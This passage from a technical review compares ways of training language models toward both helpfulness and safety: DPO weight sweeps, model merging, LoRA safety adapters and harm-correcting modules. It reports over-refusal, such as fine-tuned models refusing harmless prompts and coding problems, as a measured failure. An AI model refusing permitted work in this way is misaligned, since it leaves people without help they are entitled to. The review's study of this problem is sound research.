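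Liang and colleagues varied the strengths for their own DPO method. On Llama-3.1-8B, they moved each strength from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and both scores changed smoothly in the intended direction, with little harm to the other objective. A finer sweep from 0.5 to 1.5 showed mild trade-offs. When they raised both strengths together, the scores peaked at about 1, and accuracy on a commonsense test held up within a reasonable range. These sweeps show that changing the strengths can adjust the two objectives, but there is no matching sweep for the joint methods or the soups.

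They attribute the small trade-offs to the positive similarity between the two vectors, which was between 0.34 and 0.40 on the three models. The vectors are probably similar because the same pairs are labeled for both objectives. When the more helpful response is also the safer one, both runs get an identical training example. The objectives therefore conflict only on the remaining pairs, which may matter most for safety.

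On Llama-3.2-3B, adding vectors for honesty and for counselling modestly lowered helpfulness, from 1.39 to 1.01, and harmlessness, from 3.59 to 2.67. All four scores stayed above those of the starting model. But adding only the counselling vector lowered honesty slightly below the starting model's score, so a developer who adds one objective should retest the others.

### Mixing data or merging models

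Yang and colleagues compared three data-mixing methods against twelve existing model-merging methods and their own, RESM. They trained whole networks with DPO, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which were already aligned to some extent. They used ten preference datasets and trained five specialists: one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one for helpfulness with honesty, and one for helpfulness with harmlessness. The last two were jointly trained, so the merged models benefit from some joint training.

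Their helpfulness score is the average of eight benchmarks, mostly mathematics, coding and knowledge, so it is closer to a measure of capability than to one of helpfulness. Honesty is the share of answers without hallucinations. Harmlessness is the average of the share of harmful prompts that get a safe reply (SaladBench) and the share of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts that get an answer (OR-Bench). The normalised gain is the average percentage improvement over the starting model on the three objectives.

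For Llama-3-8B, the results include:

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe replies (SaladBench) | Harmless prompts answered (OR-Bench) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 | – |
| Best data mixture (Hummer) | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 | 10.16% |
| Rewarded soups | 59.93 | 57.55 | 90.86 | 50.08 | 9.60% |
| TIES | 58.78 | 54.33 | 89.13 | 29.07 | 0.49% |
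| TSVM | 59.30 | 56.20 | 89.43 | 67.76 | 13.00% |
| RESM | 59.62 | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 | 14.97% |

RESM, which reweights orthogonalised updates, has the highest gain. Harmlessness accounts for 11.6 of its 14.97 points, and all of that comes from refusing fewer harmless prompts. The starting model answered 27% of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench, and RESM answered 69%. The share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell from 91.16% to 89.92%. That works out to about 560 more answers to the 1,319 harmless prompts and about 23 more unsafe replies to the 1,817 harmful ones. Many developers would accept that trade, but most people wouldn't expect it from a 35% gain in harmlessness.

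The normalised gain also gives more weight to improvement on whichever score starts lowest. Adding 10 points to the OR-Bench score raises it by about 2.8 points, while adding 10 to average helpfulness raises it by 5.7 and adding 10 to honesty, which starts at 53.5, raises it by 6.2. A one-point fall in safe replies lowers it by less than 0.3. The separate columns are therefore more useful to readers who care more about dangerous answers than about needless refusals.

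The best data mixture, Hummer, is named after the method it uses to filter out conflicting examples. It had the highest helpfulness and the most safe replies in this table. Its reported harmlessness average is 73.21, but the mean of its two scores is 71.1, and correcting this lowers its normalised gain to about 9%, just below that of rewarded soups. The two are hard to rank anyway, since Hummer gave more safe replies, soups were more honest, and both answered half of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench.

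On Mistral-7B the differences were much smaller:

| Method | Honesty | Safe replies (SaladBench) | Harmless prompts answered (OR-Bench) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 | – |
| Best data mixture (Hummer) | 62.05 | 81.85 | 75.28 | 1.53% |
| Rewarded soups | 60.71 | 81.43 | 72.51 | −0.16% |
| TIES | 58.73 | 82.15 | 81.13 | 0.99% |
| TSVM | 61.10 | 83.25 | 78.51 | 2.45% |
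| RESM | 61.50 | 84.25 | 80.25 | 3.36% |

Mistral, as a starting model, was less safe and less prone to refuse than the other base model. RESM improved its helpfulness and harmlessness scores by more than the best data mixture did, though honesty fell slightly. Mistral therefore provides better evidence for merging, even though its headline gain is far smaller. Rewarded soups did slightly worse overall than the unmerged starting model. The choice of merging method matters here, so the result supports RESM and TSVM rather than merging in general.

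A separate experiment suggests that the data mixtures weren't the best joint baselines. Yang and colleagues trained one Llama model in three stages, first on helpfulness with honesty, then on helpfulness with harmlessness, and finally on helpfulness alone. It reached a normalised gain of 12.21%, more than any data mixture. It also gave more safe replies (90.63%) and answered more of the harmless prompts (71.61%) than RESM in the table above, but its honesty score was much lower, at 53.20. On Mistral, the same procedure gained only 0.35%. So the order of training can matter as much as the choice between mixing and merging, at least on one of the two models.

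Tuning was also uneven. The specialists were the best of several runs with different learning rates and DPO coefficients. For the simplest data mixture, Yang and colleagues tried three proportions and reported the best. That is a modest search compared with a dozen merging methods that have their own scaling and sparsity settings.

### Why joint training can sacrifice an objective

Joint training with a weighted sum can raise the total reward while one objective gets worse. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a simple rule for when this happens. Let $g$ be the combined score that training maximises. A small, KL-penalised step of size $\eta$ multiplies the probability of each response $y$ by $e^{\eta g(y)}$ and then rescales the probabilities. Expanding the effect on the average of any reward $r_m$ gives

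$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r_m]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[r_m]=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,g)+O(\eta^2),$$

with the covariance taken over the model's own responses to a prompt and then averaged over prompts. An objective improves if the responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on that objective, and it declines if they tend to score badly. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term per objective:

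$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,g)=\sum_j\mu_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j).$$

To apply this to safety, suppose that a response to a dangerous request scores 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, and that the model responds safely with probability $p$. Suppose also that unsafe responses score higher on helpfulness by $d$ on average. The covariance between safety and the combined score is then

$$p(1-p)\,(\mu_S-\mu_H d).$$

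With equal preference weights, safety improves only if $d$ is less than 1. If the helpfulness reward model gives compliance a 1.5-point advantage ($d=1.5$), safety improves only if its weight is above 0.6. In the simplest case, with one safe and one unsafe response, each step changes the log-odds of the safe one by $\eta(\mu_S-\mu_Hd)$. With equal weights, $d=1.5$ and $\eta=1$, a model that starts out 90% safe would be about 42% safe after ten steps and 6% safe after twenty. A penalty for moving away from the original model would eventually stop this decline. The weighted reward increases at every step, so the training curve for the total reward would not reveal the problem.

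This doesn't make separate training safer. A helpfulness specialist corresponds to $\mu_S=0$, so it loses safety faster on the same request, and the merge then has to restore it. Lu and Jiang's results show how much specialists can lose. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, apparently without LoRA. Training on accuracy alone gave a final accuracy of 53.5%, compared with 35.9% for joint training on all three rewards. But the clarity specialist solved only 13.4% of the problems, and the conciseness specialist solved none. They didn't merge the three specialists, and it's hard to guess how well a merge would work when one of them can't solve any problems.

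The losses under joint training were common but depended on the model. Lu and Jiang tested one method of their own and nine other ways of combining objectives, including weighted sums, a Lagrangian method and methods that combine gradients. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy fell substantially from its peak while another objective improved, and 18 of those runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. One joint baseline on one model can therefore make joint training look much better or worse than it generally is.

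The COVER method tracks each objective's covariance during training and raises that objective's weight if the covariance falls below a target. With the highest target tested, final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, with some loss of conciseness. By the end of training, accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so a fixed weight near that value might have worked as well. COVER did not prevent a collapse on news summaries, where the model learned to write about four tokens instead of 44.

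The law predicts only the next small step. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from its peak even though its covariance with the combined score was almost never negative. The experiments also provide little evidence about refusals. In the one test that used PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, a toxic-language classifier scored harmlessness, which averaged 0.999 before training, and helpfulness was based on word count. The argument for helpfulness and safety rests on sound mathematics and on the assumption that reward models often score compliance well above refusal.

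### How low rank changes the balance

Joint training with LoRA has a further complication, because the adapter can follow some gradients better than others. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a full weight matrix, and absorb the constant $\alpha/r$ into $B$. A gradient step of size $\epsilon$ on the two factors changes the weight update by approximately

$$-\epsilon\,\big(GA^\top A+BB^\top G\big),$$

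instead of the $-\epsilon G$ of full fine-tuning. Since $B$ starts at zero, only the first term matters initially, and it keeps just the part of $G$ that lies along the input directions in $A$. For a rank-16 adapter on a layer with 4,096 inputs, that is 16 directions.

*GA-LoRA*, a 2026 thesis, studies two effects of this restriction on joint training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In directional distortion, LoRA's update points in a different direction from the update full fine-tuning would make. In trade-off distortion, the restriction weakens the objectives' gradients by different amounts, which changes how much each objective influences the update. For example, if an adapter keeps 20% of the helpfulness gradient's size and 5% of the safety gradient's, preference weights of 0.5 each act like weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

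The thesis corrects this by estimating how much of each gradient survives and dividing that objective's weight by that estimate. In the example, the weights become 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, which gives the two objectives equal influence. A second correction periodically recomputes the LoRA factors with an SVD so that they follow the directions the model weights have been moving in.

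In tests with DPO on four models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen 3 8B, the reweighted version generally ranked preference pairs more accurately than ordinary LoRA. The gains were largest for harmlessness pairs and bigger models. Results on benchmarks of actual behaviour were mixed, so better-balanced gradients evidently don't guarantee better answers, perhaps because ranking two given responses is easier than writing a good one.

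Separately trained adapters don't have to share a set of directions, which affects the comparison between merging and joint training. If two merged rank-16 adapters beat one joint rank-16 adapter, part of the advantage may come from the extra capacity, and a joint adapter of rank 32 might remove it.

### LoRA on both sides

Xu and colleagues make the most direct comparison of separate and joint training. Every method used DPO to train rank-64 LoRA adapters for LLaMA-2-7B on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, a 10,000-pair dataset. The joint methods were MODPO and a weighted sum of the two DPO losses, each with a separate run for every balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. The study compared these with rewarded soups, sequential training and its own method, Multi-Value Alignment (MVA), using reward models to score each method's full Pareto front.

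MVA trains its adapters almost separately. The first adapter uses ordinary DPO. The second adds a penalty for statistical dependence on the first:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{HSIC}(\theta_1,\theta_2),\qquad \mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KCLC).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, $K$ and $L$ contain the similarities among $m$ samples from each of the two updates, and $C$ subtracts the averages. This measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is near zero if the two updates are unrelated and detects relationships that cosine similarity misses. The second run needs the first adapter's weights but not its data. MVA then tries mixing weights between 0 and 1 for each adapter independently, so it can add both at full strength, and keeps the merged models that no other merged model dominates on validation prompts.

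MVA's front was better than every baseline's on both datasets. Xu and colleagues report that plain soups improved only moderately on the specialists, with the worst interference on HH-RLHF, where the objectives conflict more. MODPO and the weighted sum did reasonably well. GPT-4 usually preferred MVA's answers when comparing the best model from each method.

An ablation on HH-RLHF separates the two changes that distinguish MVA from a soup:

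| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B without adapters | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Neither change | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Independent mixing weights only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Dependence penalty only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both (MVA) | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Dropping the requirement that the mixing weights add up to 1 improved both scores without any new training, so some of the weakness of plain soups in this study comes from dilution. The penalty helped much more, but it's not clear why. Raising its coefficient from 1 to 50 made little difference, which is odd given how much the penalty helped. The reasoning behind the penalty is also shaky. Xu and colleagues define interference as the dot product of the two objectives' gradients and treat a large value as harmful, but a large positive value means that a step for one objective also helps the other.

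Several things favoured MVA in this comparison. Merging two rank-64 adapters allows an update of rank 128, twice that of the joint models. MVA could also search a grid of mixing weights without further training, whereas each extra point on a joint front required another training run. This is a practical advantage of separate adapters, but the denser sampling may explain part of MVA's better front. The joint models might also have improved if their updates had been scaled up.

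Two LoRA studies from earlier sections, by Karouzos and Aletras (on their Qwen models) and by He and colleagues, found that plain soups did about as well as joint training at fixed weights. In both studies, training for many balances at once did better than either method. *MapReduce LoRA* (2025) compares soups with its own merged adapters and with MORL-D, a multi-objective reinforcement learning method, but for image and video generation.

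The largest gap in the LoRA evidence is still over-refusal, which neither Xu and colleagues nor Karouzos and Aletras measured. Both studies with full fine-tuning measured it, and it changed how their results looked. A model on a front based on reward scores could refuse most requests containing the word "kill" without the scores showing it. Running OR-Bench or XSTest prompts on every point of the existing fronts would require no new training, and developers would probably learn more from it than from another merging method.

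## Adding a safety update to a model with specialised skills

Many developers want to make a specialised model, such as one for medicine or mathematics, safer without losing its skill. Some of these models never had safety training, and others lost part of it during later fine-tuning. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) treats it as a general property of LoRA adapters trained on a domain that the model stops refusing harmful prompts once the adapter is added.

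Joint training mixes safety examples into the domain data, so it needs both. *You Snooze, You Lose* points out that developers often lack good safety data, and that privacy rules, licences or storage limits can make the original domain data unavailable. A safety update trained separately doesn't need the domain data.

### MergeAlign

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, take the safety update from a model that another developer has already aligned. Their method, MergeAlign, needs a pre-trained model $\theta$, a domain expert $\theta_d$ trained from it, and a general assistant $\theta_a$ also trained from it. It adds both task vectors to the pre-trained weights:

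$$\tau_d=\theta_d-\theta,\qquad \tau_a=\theta_a-\theta,\qquad \hat\theta=\theta+\tau_d+\tau_a.$$

This is plain addition with both mixing weights set to 1, and it takes three or four minutes on one GPU. Thakkar and colleagues merged full models, not LoRA adapters. They combined Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two experts based on Llama-3-8B, one for medicine and one for finance. They compared the results with preference training of each expert, using LoRA with either DPO or ORPO (a similar method that needs no reference model). They also tried Slerp, which interpolates between the two models' full weights along an arc.

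The knowledge scores below average five benchmarks per domain. The safety scores are the percentages of responses that a classifier judged safe, first on 659 prompts from HH-RLHF's red-team data and then on 3,021 from BeaverTails:

| Model | Medical knowledge | Safety, medicine | Financial knowledge | Safety, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.07 | 98.78 / 99.30 | 70.84 | 98.78 / 99.30 |
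| Unmerged expert | 61.37 | 29.74 / 67.80 | 74.47 | 52.95 / 79.70 |
| Expert with ORPO | 59.75 | 45.82 / 81.46 | 74.14 | 49.62 / 83.74 |
| Expert with DPO | 59.45 | 39.60 / 68.52 | 70.42 | 35.05 / 68.48 |
| Slerp | 62.20 | 92.26 / 95.46 | 73.24 | 92.41 / 96.25 |
| MergeAlign | 61.33 | 98.33 / 99.67 | 74.07 | 97.87 / 99.70 |

MergeAlign made both experts about as safe as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and lowered the average knowledge score by less than half a point. Scores on some individual tests changed more. In finance, accuracy on conversational questions about company reports fell from 74.4 to 67.6, while accuracy on one sentiment test rose from 65.6 to 74.3.

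The comparison with preference training favours the alignment vector, which reflects all of the alignment training behind a commercial assistant, whereas the ORPO and DPO runs used 7,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. DPO made the finance expert less safe, so this training was evidently a poor fit. With ORPO, better data raised the medical expert's BeaverTails score from 81.5 to 86.1, and training all the weights instead of an adapter raised it to 89.6. Thakkar and colleagues didn't try both changes together. Their results show that adding an alignment vector from a well-aligned model works better than a small amount of preference training, but not that merging beats joint training on the same data.

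The evaluation also didn't measure over-refusal. A medical model has to answer questions about overdoses and poisons, and a safety score of 99.7% doesn't show whether it still does.

MergeAlign worked less well outside these two domains. With Qwen2.5 models, it made a coding expert safer with little loss of skill, but it made a mathematics expert less safe and worse at mathematics. Randomly dropping half of each update with DARE improved both safety and mathematical ability but didn't solve the problem. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is very sensitive to changes in the weights, though they didn't test this explanation.

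### Safety adapters for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. Fine-tuning all their weights on refusals makes them safer but often much worse at reasoning, a loss called the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that a small adapter avoids most of this loss. They trained the adapter directly on the reasoning model, so, unlike MergeAlign's alignment vector, it could adjust to the weights it would be added to.

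The main experiments used 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The training data consisted only of harmful requests paired with refusals. The experiments measured safety on 310 harmful prompts, and capability on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and two coding tests.

With rank-4 adapters, the best 7B checkpoints matched or slightly beat the original model on mathematics and coding and were slightly worse on science. On a scale from 0 to 1, their safety score was about 0.03 lower than with full fine-tuning. The 14B model became about as safe as it did with full fine-tuning, but its reasoning performance showed a small, persistent drop. Higher ranks generally reduced reasoning performance further, and rank 64 was also less safe than rank 4. A later version of the paper recommends rank 1 and finds that adapting a single type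 of matrix in the feed-forward blocks is often enough.

Some of the safety tax is probably over-refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned model often refused coding problems unless the test supplied the opening of its reply. A model that refuses a coding problem scores zero on it, even if it could have solved it. Benchmark scores therefore reflect refusals of ordinary questions, but the study doesn't test whether the model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

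Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the benefit of low rank with a linear model that has already learned a base task and then trains only on a safety task. Nothing in the safety data rewards the base task, so full fine-tuning erases it completely. A rank-$r$ adapter can change only $r$ directions. If safety needs $r_s$ of them, the adapter uses the other $\Delta=r-r_s$ to erase the strongest directions of the base task. The resulting loss on the base task is at most about

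$$C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\text{stable rank of the base task}},$$

where $C$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Stable rank, defined in the section on interference, is high when a matrix has many directions of similar strength. Suppose safety needs one direction and the developer chooses rank 4, so $\Delta=3$. For a base task with a stable rank of 118.5, one of the values in their simulations, the loss is at most 2.5% of $C$. With a stable rank of 15.5, it could reach 19%.

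They argue that reasoning is complex enough to have a high stable rank, while refusal depends on very few directions. To test this, they trained a safety adapter on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, and measured its performance on simpler language tasks. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and task performance, as their theory predicts.

Results on larger models fit this explanation less well. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained safety adapters on three ordinary instruction-following models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and LoRA worked well on all of them. Model size or the choice of tests might explain the failure on the 1.5B model better than the simplicity of instruction following does.

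Mou and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same refusals, and with full fine-tuning on a mixture of 4,000 refusals and 12,000 general examples. These are percentages for two of the models:

| Model and training | Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Full, refusals only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
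| Full, mixed data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, refusals only | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Full, refusals only | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| Full, mixed data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, refusals only | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |

The adapters removed most of the unsafe answers and lowered each capability score by about a point or less, except on Mistral-7B, where MMLU fell by 3.5 points. Unsafe answers from that model fell from 56.70% to 7.15%. The fully fine-tuned Llama scored 9.34 on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice test, so it must often have given no valid answer. Mou and colleagues found by manual inspection that such models frequently refused harmless instructions.

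LoRA trained on safety alone therefore had a better trade-off than joint training with full fine-tuning. But this comparison changed both the data and the method, and Mou and colleagues didn't train an adapter on the mixed data to separate their effects. Training adapters with DPO instead of refusal training reduced unsafe answers much less, to 29.40% for Qwen and 11.15% for Llama.

They also tested adding safety adapters in three rounds, each for a new group of adversarial prompts. Llama's unsafe answers fell from 18.30% to 10.80%, then 5.75%, then 1.50%, while its score for open-ended conversation fell from 7.43 to 7.16 out of 10. Both models ended with a higher rate of unsafe answers than after training one adapter in a single round (1.50% against 0.45% for Llama, and 14.55% against 7.80% for Qwen). The two approaches probably used the same total data, in which case training on everything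 at once produced safer models.

### What orthogonality adds

Mou and colleagues report that safety adapters work in directions largely orthogonal to the original weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report only that their adapters overlap with the original weights slightly less than full fine-tuning updates do. Both groups suggest that low overlap helps protect the model's skills. However, low overlap is weak evidence for this, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction already has only about 6% of its length within any given set of 16 directions ($\sqrt{16/4096}$). An adapter would have to learn something quite specific to overlap much.

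Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the idea more directly by reducing the overlap. A penalty during training made little consistent difference. They also projected the finished update away from the 64 strongest output directions $U$ and input directions $V$ of the original matrix:

$$\Delta W\leftarrow c\,(I-UU^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I-VV^\top).$$

With $c=1$, the model became less safe, so some of the removed part had contributed to safety. Raising $c$ to as much as 1.25 compensated for this. The best projected 14B model was then safer than ordinary LoRA and scored higher on the AIME and GPQA reasoning tests. Its trade-off between safety and performance was slightly better on one coding test and slightly worse on the other. The paper describes the gains as modest and inconsistent, which seems right. A developer would probably gain more from choosing a low rank.

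### Modules that correct harmful answers

Instead of changing every answer, a developer can run a safety adapter only when it's needed. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, check each answer after the model has written it:

1. The unmodified base model writes a complete response.
2. A router, itself an adapter, reads the response and assigns it to one of six types of harm: profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence or general harm. If it finds no harm, the response goes to the user unchanged.
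3. Otherwise, a short marker in the text activates the adapter for that type of harm, which writes a corrected response.

Ordinary LoRA adapters would make this slow. A language model stores intermediate results for each token it reads in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process earlier text again. An ordinary adapter changes these results for every token, so switching it on means reprocessing the whole conversation. Campbell and colleagues use Activated LoRA, which changes the weights only for tokens after the marker, so the stored results for earlier text remain valid.

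In five-turn conversations with a 2-billion-parameter Granite model, the delay before the first token stayed constant as the conversation grew, but increased with ordinary LoRA. Campbell and colleagues expect the system to run 7 to 20 times faster than with ordinary LoRA, but they take this figure from earlier work on Activated LoRA. The comparison also leaves out the largest delays for users. If a 500-token answer is harmful, the model has to write about 1,000 tokens in total. If harmful text must never appear on screen, all users have to wait for the router to check the whole response, even when it is harmless.

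The router classified harms well, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) above 80%. The trained correctors are harder to justify. These are average win rates against the original harmful response for the 8B Granite model on SafeRLHF data, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge:

| System | Average win rate over six harms |
|---|---|
| Untrained Granite, prompted to correct the response | 98.5% |
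| Separate correction adapters | 98.7% |
| Router with correction adapters | 87.8% |

The adapters did no better than the same model without them, and adding the router lowered the win rate by 11 points. Router mistakes are a likely reason. Corrections also handle only one type of harm at a time.

Campbell and colleagues say that their system preserves task performance, but they report no tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. The design offers some protection, because any answer that passes the router is exactly what the base model wrote. Capability can fall only when the router flags a harmless answer, so the false positive rate is the main thing to measure.

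*CLEAR* (2026) intervenes before the model writes a harmful draft. A gate assigns the prompt a risk score $g$, and each adapted layer then computes $Wh+g\,\Delta W h$, where $h$ is the layer's input. A prompt with a score of zero gets the original model. The drawback is that the score is based on the request alone. The request for the convenience-store game in the first section mentions a robbery, but a good answer contains nothing harmful, so a check on the answer is more likely to allow it.

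### How a merge can lose safety

A safety update is a change relative to the model it was trained on, so it may be too small for a different model. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests when an internal score is above zero, and the original assistant scores +2. A safety adapter trained on this assistant adds only 1, because the assistant already refuses most of the time. Medical fine-tuning, done separately, subtracts 5. The assistant scores +3 with the safety adapter alone and refuses, but with both updates it scores −2 and complies. Applying the equal average of the two updates instead gives a score of 0, which is still too low for a refusal.

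There is evidence that this kind of loss happens. Hammoud and colleagues found in 2024 that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety, according to Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. Choudhary and colleagues' own study merges two safety-related skills. They fully fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, without LoRA, to grade medical prompts on four levels of harm, and separately to refuse adversarial harmful prompts. They then merged the two models with equal weights. They repeated the experiment after cutting the refusal data from about 262,000 examples to 9,000, the same number as for grading:

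| Model | Harm level correct | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal specialist, 262,000 examples | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged with DARE and TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |
| Refusal specialist, 9,000 examples | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
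| Merged by averaging | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| Merged with DARE and TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

In the first experiment, the merged models kept nearly all of the refusals but lost most of the grading skill. The two updates were almost exactly at right angles (cosine similarity 0.011), so low overlap didn't protect the weaker skill. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss to size, since the refusal update was four to five times as large as the grading update in every layer. The low grading scores may also partly reflect a clash of formats. Guessing among four levels should be right about a quarter of the time, so with scores this low, the merged models probably often refused instead of giving a grade.

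The second experiment is more worrying for safety. The refusal specialist, trained on less refusal data, still refused 77.0% of adversarial prompts, but after merging with DARE and TIES, the merged model refused 29.2%, about the same as the original model. In the first experiment, the merged model refused 85.3% with the same method and mixing weights. Testing only the two refusal specialists would not have revealed this difference.

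Several methods are designed to prevent such losses. According to *CSULoRA* (2026), SafeMERGE merges in a safety-aligned model only at layers where the fine-tuned model has departed from safe behaviour, and SPLoRA removes adapter layers that are likely to harm safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and reports that this reduces the damage to safety and improves task performance. For a LoRA adapter, this means giving the domain update a mixing weight below 1. None of these methods guarantees a safe result, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists keeping medical models safe through a merge as an open problem.

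### Testing every mixing weight

Changing the mixing weight can also affect some measures of safety more than others. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models, using mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base model's score. Scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed, so neither measure alone shows how merging affects safety.

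The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model alone. That may hold for these models, but it isn't a general law. The mathematics expert became less safe when Thakkar and colleagues added an alignment vector to it, even though the vector came from a safer model. (They added both updates at full strength, so this isn't an exact counterexample to a claim about interpolation.)

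A developer who offers users a choice of mixing weights needs to test the merged model at every setting on offer, and again whenever an adapter changes. The tests should cover harmful requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, and the specialised skill itself. Somebody should also read the answers, because merging can degrade the text even when overall performance seems to improve, as *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* found in experiments on sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

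Testing all eleven positions of one slider is practical, since the 310 harmful prompts that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used would require 3,410 answers. But even if a setting produces no unsafe answers to 310 prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could be about 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts). Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts per setting, or 33,000 answers for the slider. The 66 combinations of three adapters in steps of 0.1 would require 198,000. A developer who can't test that many answers should offer fewer settings.
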